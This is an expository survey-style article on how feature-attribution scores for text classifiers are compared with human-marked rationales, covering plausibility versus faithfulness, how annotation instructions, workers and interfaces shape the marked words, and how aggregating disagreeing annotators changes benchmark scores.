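# Agreement between feature-attribution methods and human word-level rationales

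## What is compared, and why

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a given review was classified as positive. Researchers have therefore built methods that estimate how much each word contributed to the result. They often judge these methods by comparing the scores with the words that people mark as the reason for the same label.

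The sentence "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight" is labeled positive. The classifier computes one number per category from the sentence and converts those numbers into probabilities, perhaps 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative. It predicts the category with the highest probability.

Feature attribution gives each of the ten words a score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of word i to the model's prediction. "Delight" might get 0.6, "drags" −0.4 and "is" a score near zero. Some methods get these numbers by deleting a word and recording how the output changes. Others use gradients, fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, or average a word's contribution over many combinations of words.

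To produce a human rationale, a person reads the sentence and marks the words that justify the label. Here the person marked "acting", "real" and "delight", which a dataset stores as ten zeros and ones: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). This list is cruder than the attribution because it doesn't show how much each word matters, and "drags", which counts against the label, gets the same zero as "is". The rationale also doesn't describe any particular classifier, since the person was justifying the label and may never have seen a model's output.

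### From training hint to answer key

People first marked rationales to train classifiers, not to grade explanations. A film review used as training data has hundreds of words but only one label, and nothing in the data shows which words justify that label. To address this, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away. They then used the highlights in training a support vector machine, a classifier that here gives each word a weight and adds up the weights.

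For each training review they made extra copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review the requirement is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where x is the original, v the copy, w the list of word weights and μ the required margin. (The training procedure tolerates violations at a cost.) If "real delight" were one highlighted phrase in the example, the remnant "The plot drags but the acting is a" would have to score lower than the full sentence. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, followed this with a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, again as a source of hints for the learner.

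Later researchers tested explanations against such marks. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), for instance, put the movie reviews into a benchmark that scores explanations partly by their agreement with human rationales.

I think the change of job matters more than it looks.

Rationales used to train a model can be incomplete without doing much harm. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, and accuracy still reached 91.7% when only half of the training reviews had rationales. Missing marks are a bigger problem when rationales are used to score explanations, because an explanation that picks out a good but unmarked word loses points. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller marks for part of the movie reviews.

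Unmarked words can also carry useful information. When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, accuracy fell, which suggests the highlights contained much of the usable evidence. Accuracy fell further when they kept only the highlighted phrases. Part of that second drop may come from training on snippets and testing on whole reviews, but a classifier that uses words outside the rationale is not necessarily making a mistake.

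Many papers use "rationale" for the words a model highlights as well as for those a person highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, arguing that "rationalisation" attributes a human intent to the selection that may not match what the model does.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of this literature now relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

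An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier relies almost entirely on the word "but", because "but" usually comes before praise in the short reviews it was trained on. A method that ranks "but" highest is faithful, though few readers would find the result convincing. Now suppose a sham method ignores the classifier and looks each word up in a list of pleasant words. It highlights "delight" every time and looks sensible, yet it contains no information about the classifier. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) illustrates the first case with two explanations of a positive film review. One highlights the words a reader would expect and the other highlights irrelevant ones, and both may be faithful to the models they explain.

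Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Correct labels don't help, because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and comparing it with what the model ought to have done favours plausibility. Better user performance with explanations doesn't show that they are faithful either. If a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong,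 users will trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlighted item is arbitrary.

By this argument, overlap with human rationales concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sun describes it as a common proxy for plausibility, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that it does not establish whether the model relied on the words in question. Some researchers ask people about plausibility directly. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tested whether a person could work out the correct label from the highlighted words alone, and which style of highlight people preferred to read. For *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), raters scored plausibility from 1 to 5, guided by whether they would select similar words themselves. They were also instructed to score faithfulness, though they saw only the text, the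 highlights and the predicted label. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, the raters could not judge faithfulness from these.

### Three purposes for one score

Researchers use agreement with human rationales to choose among explanation methods, to check whether a model relies on sensible words, and to predict whether users will find an explanation convincing. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions all three uses in the paragraph that introduces its agreement measure.

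Atanasova and colleagues show a tweet for which different methods produce conflicting word scores from the same classifier, so users need a way to choose between methods. They treat agreement with people as a simple approximation to the quality of the scores. This reasoning depends mostly on an unstated assumption that the classifier, because it performs well, uses the same words that people use. If it does, the method that finds those words has described the classifier best.

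Checking a model requires the opposite assumption, that the attribution method can be trusted. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, describe human rationales as a tool for assessing whether a model has learned a label for the right reasons or through shortcuts in the dataset. Their example is a classifier meant to detect arguments that instead relies on the vocabulary of particular topics. If "but" gets the highest attribution score in the example sentence, a developer who trusts the method concludes that the classifier is at fault, while someone choosing among methods counts the result against the method. Deciding between these conclusions requires evidence, beyond the agreement score, that the model or the method is reliable.

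Kamp and colleagues also make a comparison that needs no attribution method. They take the classifier's probability for the correct label on the full text and subtract its probability on the marked words alone ("acting real delight" in the example). A result near zero means that the marked words are enough. Across their datasets, the difference was positive overall for BERT, a widely used network from 2018, and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT, which tended to be more confident when given only the marked words. The result for the same human marks can therefore differ between models. One weakness of the test is that "acting real delight" is not a sentence, so a classifier may respond oddly to it.

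Atanasova and colleagues assume that users will find explanations easier to understand when they are closer to human reasoning. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *UNIREX*, using 50 film-review sentences and five annotators. They trained one system to select the words that people mark and then predict from those words. It scored high on overlap with human rationales, but when annotators saw its highlights beside its predictions, they rated the fit at 2.97 out of 5, against 4.00 for the human rationales. When they had to guess from the highlights which of two labels the system had predicted, they were right 41.2% of the time, which is worse than chance.

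This happened because the system often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that suited the right one. In the running example, the classifier would output "negative" while the explanation highlighted "acting", "real" and "delight". That explanation overlaps perfectly with the human rationale but makes no sense as an account of the prediction. The annotators' ratings agreed only slightly, so small differences between systems in this study mean little, but a guessing rate below one half is hard to attribute to noise.

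Atanasova and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing word scores for the correct label, even when the classifier predicts a different one. The scores and the human rationales then concern the same label, but for a misclassified text, the scores explain a label the classifier did not predict.

### Why a low score has no single cause

The notation that Resck and colleagues use makes the difficulty visible. Slightly simplified, agreement on one text is

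m(e(f, x, k), r),

where f is the classifier, x the text, k the label, e the attribution method, r the human rationale and m the measure of overlap. Even with the text, label and measure settled, the result depends on the model, the method and the human marks together.

Suppose the three highest-scoring words in the example are "plot", "drags" and "but", so the overlap is zero. Three different situations could produce this same score. The classifier may really depend on those words. It may instead depend on "delight", and the method has failed to detect this. Or the marks may be too narrow, because another reader could reasonably have included "but", which turns the sentence from complaint to praise.

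Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show that the first possibility is plausible. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, compared with about 25% expected from random choice among four options. A person would normally need the question and would mark words relevant to it. An attribution that accurately reflects this model might give the question very little weight, and would therefore score badly against human marks.

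Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should never use human rationales as ground truth for attribution methods. Their experiment covers only one model and one task, so it cannot show how often sentiment classifiers behave this way. They also concede that agreement means something, because most attribution methods don't use human rationales, so any resemblance must have another source, possibly the model's own reasoning.

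An agreement score depends on the classifier, the attribution method and the human rationales, so a difference between two scores is easier to interpret when only one of these varies. If two methods are applied to the same classifier and compared with the same rationales, the difference must come from the methods, though the higher-scoring method may not be the more faithful one. If the classifier varies instead, the difference may mean that the two classifiers use different words, or that the method works better on one kind of network than on the other.

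Comparisons across demographic groups are harder to control because both the texts and the human marks change from group to group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares agreement across posts that target different groups, using a hate-speech dataset with word-level human marks. A lower score for one group could mean that the classifier relies on the group's name instead of the abuse, or that annotators marked those posts differently.

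## Collecting human rationales: how instructions, workers and interface change the marked words

Researchers make several decisions that affect which words annotators mark, but they treat the marks as fixed when they compute an agreement score. For "The plot drags but the acting is a real delight", one annotator might click only "delight", while another might drag the cursor from "the acting" to the end of the sentence. The first rationale then contains one of the sentence's ten words and the second contains six, although both annotators think the sentence is positive for the same reason.

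### Who annotates

Zaidan and colleagues produced the original Movie Reviews rationales themselves, with one of the three authors marking 1,800 reviews. Later datasets mostly come from crowdsourcing sites, where strangers do short tasks for small payments. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best known of these sites.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the choice of workers matters. They took 100 texts each from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For each text, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the correct answer and decided whether each word was important for supporting it. Chiang and Lee kept the instructions the same and varied the minimum approval rate, which is the share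 of a worker's past tasks that clients must have accepted.

The instructions warned that Chiang and Lee would reject submissions with no marked words, but about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had none when the minimum was 80%, compared with about 1.7% when it was 95%. Working time was harder to interpret. Chiang and Lee expected a text to take about 40 seconds, and on CoS-E the average rose from 22 seconds in the 80% group to 52 seconds in the 95% group. On SST-2 the 80% group was the slowest, at 71 seconds, but roughly a third of its workers took less than 30 seconds and another third took more than 90.

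A high approval rate didn't guarantee usable marks. In every group, some workers marked only the first word of a text, often "the" or "a", or scattered their marks over punctuation and function words. Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification also produced consistently poor work. Chiang and Lee found these cases by reading submissions, so they can't say how common such cases were. For the rest of the study, they ran ten trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand. This removed careless workers, but it made the later results depend partly on what Chiang and Lee considered a valid annotation.

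### Whether annotators see a label or choose one

Most of these projects give annotators the label and ask them to justify it, which guarantees that the marked words match the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, points out that this also assumes the annotator believes the label. An annotator who doubts it can only guess what convinced someone else. Wiegreffe and Marasović would prefer the same person to choose the label and mark the words. Where that is impossible, they suggest asking annotators whether they agree with the label.

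Few studies have measured this effect. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators on 50 reviews under each arrangement, and the timing figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people marked. All four seem to have marked more phrases per kilobyte of text when they chose the label themselves, with increases from about 3% to about 60%. The two sets contained different reviews, which may explain part of the difference.

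Annotators who choose different labels can also mark the same words as evidence for opposite judgments. One annotator marked a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review positive. Another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative. If the annotators had been told the review was positive, the second would have had to look for praise.

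### What annotators have to mark

Tan (2022) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that asking annotators why a text has its label is too open-ended to produce useful answers, so researchers ask narrower "proxy questions" instead. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important reasons to see or avoid the film, while Sen and colleagues (2020) asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. Annotators may mark different words for these two questions, since "Bring the kids" might persuade someone to go without expressing much sentiment.

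Rationales also differ in how much of the evidence they mark. A rationale is sufficient if the marked words alone justify the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence, so that the remaining words no longer support the label. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, "great" appears twice in a review and the annotator marks it once. This is a valid justification even if the classifier used the other "great".

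In the Movie Reviews validation data, the original rationales cover 7.45% of the text, and the comprehensive ones that DeYoung and colleagues added cover 19.10%. The annotators who made the comprehensive marks chose more passages (about 12 per review instead of 8) and longer ones (12.8 tokens on average instead of 6.6; a token is a word or punctuation mark). They were different people from the original annotators and marked fewer reviews, so the instructions may not account for the whole increase.

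Chiang and Lee isolated the effect of instructions by giving their hand-picked workers seven versions of the same task. Four used loose wording, asking workers to mark the words, or the parts, that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it. The fifth defined a word as important if removing it would make the worker less confident in the answer, and asked workers to mark those words. The last two used the loose "parts that support" wording but added four worked examples, which showed minimal single words in one version and complete phrases in the other. The table gives the average share of each text that workers marked and, in brackets, the share of those marks that fell on stop words such as "the" and "is".

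| Instruction | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% (21%) | 32% (17%) |
| Words that are critical | 29% (17%) | 43% (24%) |
| Parts that support | 32% (24%) | 30% (17%) |
| Parts that are critical | 38% (27%) | 36% (19%) |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% (10%) | 20% (10%) |
| Examples with single words | 36% (24%) | 33% (16%) |
| Examples with full phrases | 45% (28%) | 38% (24%) |

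The removal instruction produced the shortest rationales on both datasets and the fewest stop words. In a 20-word film sentence, workers given this instruction would mark about four words, compared with nine when the examples showed full phrases. The last two rows differ only in their examples, so the examples clearly had an effect too. The four loose wordings show no consistent pattern. "Critical" gave shorter rationales than "support" in one comparison and longer ones in the other three. Chiang and Lee don't report margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences may be noise.

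On SST-2, workers who followed the removal instruction also agreed with each other more than workers who followed any other instruction. Examples did not improve agreement. Most of the SST-2 agreement results did not hold on CoS-E.

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, ran a larger experiment with 332 participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Everyone read the same ten film reviews, 2,254 words in total, labeled each one positive or negative, and then marked a rationale for their label. The reviews included strongly worded, long, short and ambiguous ones. Each participant saw only one version of the task, and the analysis uses 18 people per version.

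The first phase compared six instructions. Two used the wordings of Zaidan and Sen, one neutrally requested the most important words and phrases, and one requested only those words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. The other two asked participants to aim for 10% to 20% of the words, one with a running counter on the screen and one without. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instruction, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also chose similar words under each instruction. When Sullivan and colleagues counted how many of the 18 people marked each word, the counts for any two instructions had a correlation of at least 0.91.

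This may not contradict Chiang and Lee, because the experiments varied different things. Sullivan and colleagues compared several ways of asking for important words and phrases, much like the four loose wordings in the table. They didn't test a removal instruction or examples of contrasting lengths, which had the clearest effects in Chiang and Lee's study. It is still surprising that "the most important" and "ALL" led to such similar rationales. Participants may have paid little attention to the difference. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 18 people per version and some marked far more than others.

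In a second phase, some participants also marked words that supported the label they had rejected, such as "drags" in the running example. The median share of words marked was between 3.5% and 4.8%, compared with 10.3% to 12.9% for the chosen label. A participant could mark "not very interesting" as negative and "interesting" as positive. In two of the three versions, more than 70% of participants marked the same word for both labels at least once.

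### Words or phrases, clicking or dragging

The interface made more difference than the wording. In their third phase, Sullivan and colleagues kept Zaidan's instructions but changed how people could select text. Participants who could drag the cursor over several words marked a median of 14.2% of the text. When they had to click each word separately, the median fell to 5.7%, although they could still mark as many words as they wanted. It fell to 4.5% when the task also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

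Three groups of 18 people marked a review containing the phrase "worst movie I have seen". The first group could drag to select text and was asked for "words and phrases". The second was asked for the same but had to click, and the third had to click and was asked only for "words". Everyone marked "worst", but nine people in the first group, three in the second and one in the third marked the whole phrase. Single words made up 46.8% of selections in the second group and 71.0% in the third.

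The interface also changed which kinds of words participants marked. With dragging, 26.9% of the marked words were nouns and 17.1% were adjectives. In the click-only, words-only version, adjectives made up 37.4%. Participants in that version marked 22.0% of all the adjectives in the reviews, down from 31.3% with dragging, but no more than 6.7% of any other part of speech. Sullivan and colleagues note that sentiment depends heavily on adjectives, so the shift might look different in another task.

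This matters for attribution because the methods score each word separately. A method that gives nearly all its weight to "worst" finds only one of five marked words if the reference contains "worst movie I have seen", but matches the reference perfectly if it contains only "worst". Agreement can therefore change with the same classifier, the same method and possibly the same annotator opinion of the film.

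Ease of marking may explain much of the effect. Clicking five words takes more effort than dragging across them once, so people probably leave out words they consider optional. The shorter rationale isn't necessarily more accurate, because a hurried annotator could skip a short word like "not" and reverse the meaning of the marked phrase.

Participants who marked rationales with dragging took about 2.5 times as long as those who only labeled the reviews, and marking both sides took about 3.8 times as long. Participants who could only click were faster than those who could drag, but they also marked less.

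### How researchers check attention

Most projects require at least one marked word, which prevents empty submissions, but a careless worker can still mark only "the". Sullivan and colleagues added a tutorial with two quiz questions and recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95% over 100 or more earlier tasks. For the comprehensive Movie Reviews marks, DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and compared the two workers' marks on six reviews with their own.

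Camburu and colleagues mainly wanted to collect written explanations, and they used highlighted words to check them. Workers first highlighted the essential words and then wrote a sentence using them. The software required the sentence to repeat at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling and to include some words the worker had not highlighted. It rejected sentences of fewer than three tokens and copies of the original text. The researchers also searched for uninformative templates such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]" and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched.

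These checks may affect which words workers highlight, as well as the quality of the rationales. A worker who highlights ten words has to use five of them in a sentence, which is a reason to highlight fewer. Camburu and colleagues report that workers had an incentive to write short explanations and often gave only one of several arguments. They graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. These error rates cover only the written explanations, so the share of poor highlights is unknown.

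Weak checks can miss obvious failures. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that one version of CoS-E contains the misspelled explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" for 529 different questions, probably all from the same worker.

### What people can report about their own reasons

Tan argues that even when annotators are careful and the instructions are clear, the marked words may not show why people chose a label, because judging correctly is easier than explaining a judgement. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain how the engine does it. People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate facts about applicants to justify preferences based on race. Someone who marks "acting" and "delight" may likewise have been influenced by "but" without noticing.

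Tan adds that everyday explanations are always incomplete, and marked words are especially so because they show where the evidence is but not how it leads to the label. In the running example, the marks don't show that "but" makes the praise outweigh the complaint.

How serious this is depends on how the marks are used. They are weak evidence of the annotator's thinking, and when the researcher supplied the label, there was no decision to record. They are easier to defend as a justification of the label, because another reader can judge whether "real delight" supports "positive". Researchers comparing the marks with attribution methods only need them to justify the label, provided nobody describes the result as a match between human and machine reasoning.

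The removal instruction depends more on self-knowledge than the others do, because workers have to imagine the sentence without a word and predict how confident they would then be. Their relatively high agreement on SST-2 shows that they made similar predictions, which could still be wrong. Chiang and Lee didn't test the predictions directly by deleting the words and asking new readers how confident they were.

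Tan also distinguishes tasks in which a model imitates human judgement from tasks in which the label comes from elsewhere, such as predicting which tweets will become popular. People may be poor at the second kind of task, in which case the words they mark are a doubtful standard for judging a model that has found patterns they can't see.

### Three datasets and their rationale densities

Atanasova and colleagues compared attribution methods on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction. Rationale density, the share of each text that annotators marked, differs about sevenfold across these datasets.

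In e-SNLI the classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Annotators saw the label, and the highlighting rules depended on it. For contradiction they had to highlight at least one word in both sentences. For entailment they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and highlighting the hypothesis was optional, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later account of the dataset. For neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also told them to focus on the non-obvious elements and ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats.

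In one example labeled as a contradiction, the two sentences are "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The rationale is "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". "Adult" is unmarked because it appears in both sentences, yet a classifier may need it to link the two sentences to the same person. On average, a rationale contains 5.3 of an example's 27.4 tokens, or about 19%.

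Highlighting works poorly for neutral pairs. In one example, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis says a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running, and annotators can't highlight words that aren't there. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore consider the highlights for neutral pairs insufficient as justifications, and recommend that researchers first ask whether marked words can explain a label.

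For Movie Reviews, the annotator knew the label and marked an average of 8.55 passages per review. The guidelines allowed annotators to skim plot summaries and discouraged them from rereading a paragraph to look for more passages. In Atanasova and colleagues' test split, the rationales contain on average 56.18 of a review's 834.9 tokens, or about 7%. A low density is natural because the reviews are long and much of each one describes the film, but judging by the comprehensive marks, the guidelines probably lowered it further.

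Tweet Sentiment Extraction comes from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Only the competition's training tweets have public marks, so Atanasova and colleagues divided those into their own training, development and test sets. Their overview of the data doesn't cover who marked the tweets or with what instructions. On average, the rationales contain 9.99 of a tweet's 20.5 tokens, about 49%. This share may be high partly because tweets are short. The dataset has a neutral class, and if annotators marked most or all of a neutral tweet because no particular words stood out, that would also raise the average.

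These densities combine the effects of task, text length and collection method, and the three datasets alone can't separate them. In the SST-2 experiment, changing only the instructions and examples raised the density from 21% to 45%, an increase almost as large as the difference between e-SNLI and the tweets. Density matters for later comparisons because even a random ordering of words scores higher when more words are marked.

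### Whether the instructions change which method scores best

Chiang and Lee also compared their seven sets of marks with five attribution methods, applied to a BERT classifier for each dataset. For each text, they selected as many of a method's top-scoring words as the three workers had marked on average. They calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, between those words and each worker's marks, and kept the highest of the three values. Because the number of selected words matches the workers' average, longer rationales don't automatically put a method at a disadvantage.

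On SST-2, the best-scoring method depended on the instructions, even with the same classifier and sentences. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, led with 0.47 under the removal instruction. With the full-phrase examples, it fell to 0.34 and saliency led with 0.41. Saliency stayed between 0.39 and 0.42 throughout.

Other parts of the ranking were stable. On SST-2, occlusion and LIME ranked below all three gradient methods under every instruction. Occlusion hides a word and measures the change in output. The removal instruction asks people to imagine nearly the same thing, yet occlusion's agreement with the words they marked was only 0.34. On CoS-E, saliency or a version of it averaged over noisy inputs ranked first under all seven instructions, although the classifier there answered correctly only 48.5% of the time.

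The study used 100 texts and one classifier per dataset and reported no margins of error, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little. The drop of 0.13 for integrated gradients is harder to dismiss. Chiang and Lee varied only the instructions and used the same pool of selected workers throughout, while Sullivan and colleagues calculated no attribution scores, so neither experiment shows whether worker quality or a drag function would also change the ranking.

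### What a dataset's documentation must state

Chiang and Lee looked up how annotators had worked on the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark. They found detailed instructions for only four of the datasets, and the workers' qualifications and pay only for the other three, which DeYoung and colleagues had marked again.

Readers fill such gaps with guesses. DeYoung and colleagues classed the e-SNLI rationales as more or less comprehensive. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, because annotators could not mark the premise of a neutral pair and needed only one piece of evidence for a contradiction. A method that finds all the evidence would look accurate under one description and wasteful under the other. Before anyone uses a dataset's marks as a reference, its documentation should state:

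- how the researchers recruited, screened and paid annotators, and how many texts each person marked;
- whether annotators received a label or chose one, and what they could do if they disagreed with it;
- the exact instructions and examples, including whether to mark enough evidence or all of it;
- what the interface allowed, such as dragging, and any minimum, maximum or forbidden area for marks;
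- which checks led to rejected work, and how much work they rejected;
- how many people marked each text, and whether their separate marks are available;
- the rationale density, and what text it is a percentage of.

The last item matters because published figures for the share of marked words in e-SNLI differ widely. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) gives 18%, based on entailment and contradiction pairs. The averages from Atanasova and colleagues work out at 19%. DeYoung and colleagues give 27.3% for the training data and 25.6% for the validation data, but they store premise and hypothesis as separate documents and calculate the share over "relevant" documents only. Premises without marks are probably left out of their total word count, which would raise the share.

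## Disagreement between annotators and how it is combined

Careful annotators who follow the same instructions still mark different words. A dataset with several annotators per text therefore needs a rule for combining their marks into one reference, and different rules give different references. Most of the evidence comes from hate speech annotation, where annotators often disagree about the label too.

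### How far annotators agree

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an alpha of 0.49 for the marked words in HateXplain, an English dataset with three annotators per post, and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a Brazilian Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators.

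Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *HateXplain*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to classify about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hate speech, offensive or normal. If most workers considered a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted words that could justify the label. These were not always the people who had classified the post, so some may have highlighted words to support a label they would not have chosen. Mathew and colleagues also left out 919 posts for which three workers chose three different labels, where rationales would probably have differed most.

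In *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025), two graduate students marked 3,500 offensive Instagram comments in Portuguese. Both were told to mark the smallest segments that convey offence, but one marked an average of 7.7 tokens per comment and the other 5.1. The overlap between their marked passages was 0.67, counting partial matches, compared with 0.49 for random passages of the same lengths. Their agreement was therefore only about 37% of the way from random to perfect.

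In HateXplain, the words that two annotators both marked make up on average only 35% of the words that either marked. IoU-F1 usually counts a text as matched only if this overlap is at least 50%. A method that copied one annotator exactly would often fail that test against another, so a low score on this dataset doesn't show that a method does worse than a person would.

### Majority vote, union and averaging

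One HateXplain post calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Its three annotators marked nine different words between them:

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Majority | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Majority vote produces a hard rationale of six words, and the union produces one of nine. Averaging produces a soft rationale, which keeps all nine words but gives them different weights.

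Suppose an attribution method gives its three highest scores to "islamic", "refugees" and "idiot". With the same classifier and the same annotators, one of the three words is correct under majority vote and all three are correct under the union.

Majority vote removes "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, because only one of the three annotators marked it. That annotator was also the only one to label the post offensive, while the other two labeled it hate speech. Majority vote therefore discards both the annotator's label and the reason for it. The union of the marked words keeps "idiot", but it would also keep a word marked by mistake, and it tends to grow as more people annotate.

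"Majority vote" is ambiguous when only two people mark a text. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) keeps a word if the average of its marks is over 0.5. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues) keeps it if at least 50% of the annotators marked it. With three annotators, these rules give the same result. With two, the first rule keeps only the words that both people marked, while the second keeps every word that either marked. Some HateXplain posts and all the offensive comments in HateBRXplain have two rationales.

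Soft rationales involve a less visible choice. Mathew and colleagues average the marks and convert the averages into weights that add up to 1, with each word's weight proportional to

exp(a / τ),

where a is the word's average mark and τ is a setting called the temperature. If τ is 1, a word that everyone marked gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a word that nobody marked. If τ is 0.2, the ratio is about 148, and a unanimous word gets about 28 times the weight of a word that one person in three marked. The temperature thus determines how much a minority's marks count. Mathew and colleagues tuned it on validation data for classification performance, which has no obvious connection with how much those marks ought to count.

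Some studies do not combine the marks. Salles and colleagues compared each explanation with each annotator's marks and kept the better match, much as Chiang and Lee did with three workers. This preserves individual judgements, but it is lenient, because a method can match one annotator on one comment and the other on the next.

### When two metrics favour different references

*Disagreeing Rationales* also examines the effect of training models on these different references, using two families of BERT models. MRP, from Kim and colleagues, first learns to fill in hidden human marks and then learns the labels. SRA, from Eilertsen and colleagues, learns the labels while training pushes its attention weights towards the human marks. These weights control how much the network draws on each word. The study treats the attention weights as word scores and compares them with human rationales.

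The table shows two of its metrics. IoU-F1 scores the set of words a model selects, and AUPRC scores how high the model ranks the marked words. The soft row shows the better-scoring of two soft versions of SRA.

| Model and training reference | HateXplain IoU-F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain IoU-F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, hard | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.502 |
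| SRA, hard | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

On HateXplain, training MRP on the union of annotators' rationales instead of their majority vote more than triples its IoU-F1 but cuts its AUPRC by two thirds. If a researcher reported only one of these metrics, the method they recommended would depend on which one they chose.

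This result doesn't show that either reference describes people's reasons better. The two MRP models learned from different marks, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify whether both were scored against the same human marks. If not, the comparison changes both the model and the marks used to score it.

The two rows may not come from the same scoring run. The hard MRP row matches Kim and colleagues' 2022 results to the third decimal on all seven measures the two papers share, and the hard SRA row matches Eilertsen and colleagues' results in the same way. These figures look copied from the earlier papers, while the union models are new. This matters because the papers describe IoU-F1 differently. Mathew and colleagues, whose benchmark Kim and colleagues follow, compare marked spans, so a model that highlights scattered words gets little credit. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares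 whole sets of words.

Two other results make a change in scoring more likely. Token-F1, which counts overlap word by word, rises only from 0.504 to 0.534 when MRP switches to the union, so the selected words can't match the human marks much better than before. The AUPRC of 0.239 is also close to chance, because randomly ordered words score roughly the share of words that are marked, and HateXplain annotators marked about 23% of a post. The same word scores seem unlikely to rank words almost at random and still select a set that matches the marks in about half of the posts.

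The pattern doesn't appear elsewhere in the table. For SRA on HateXplain, the union slightly lowers IoU-F1 and slightly raises AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, the union lowers both metrics for both families.

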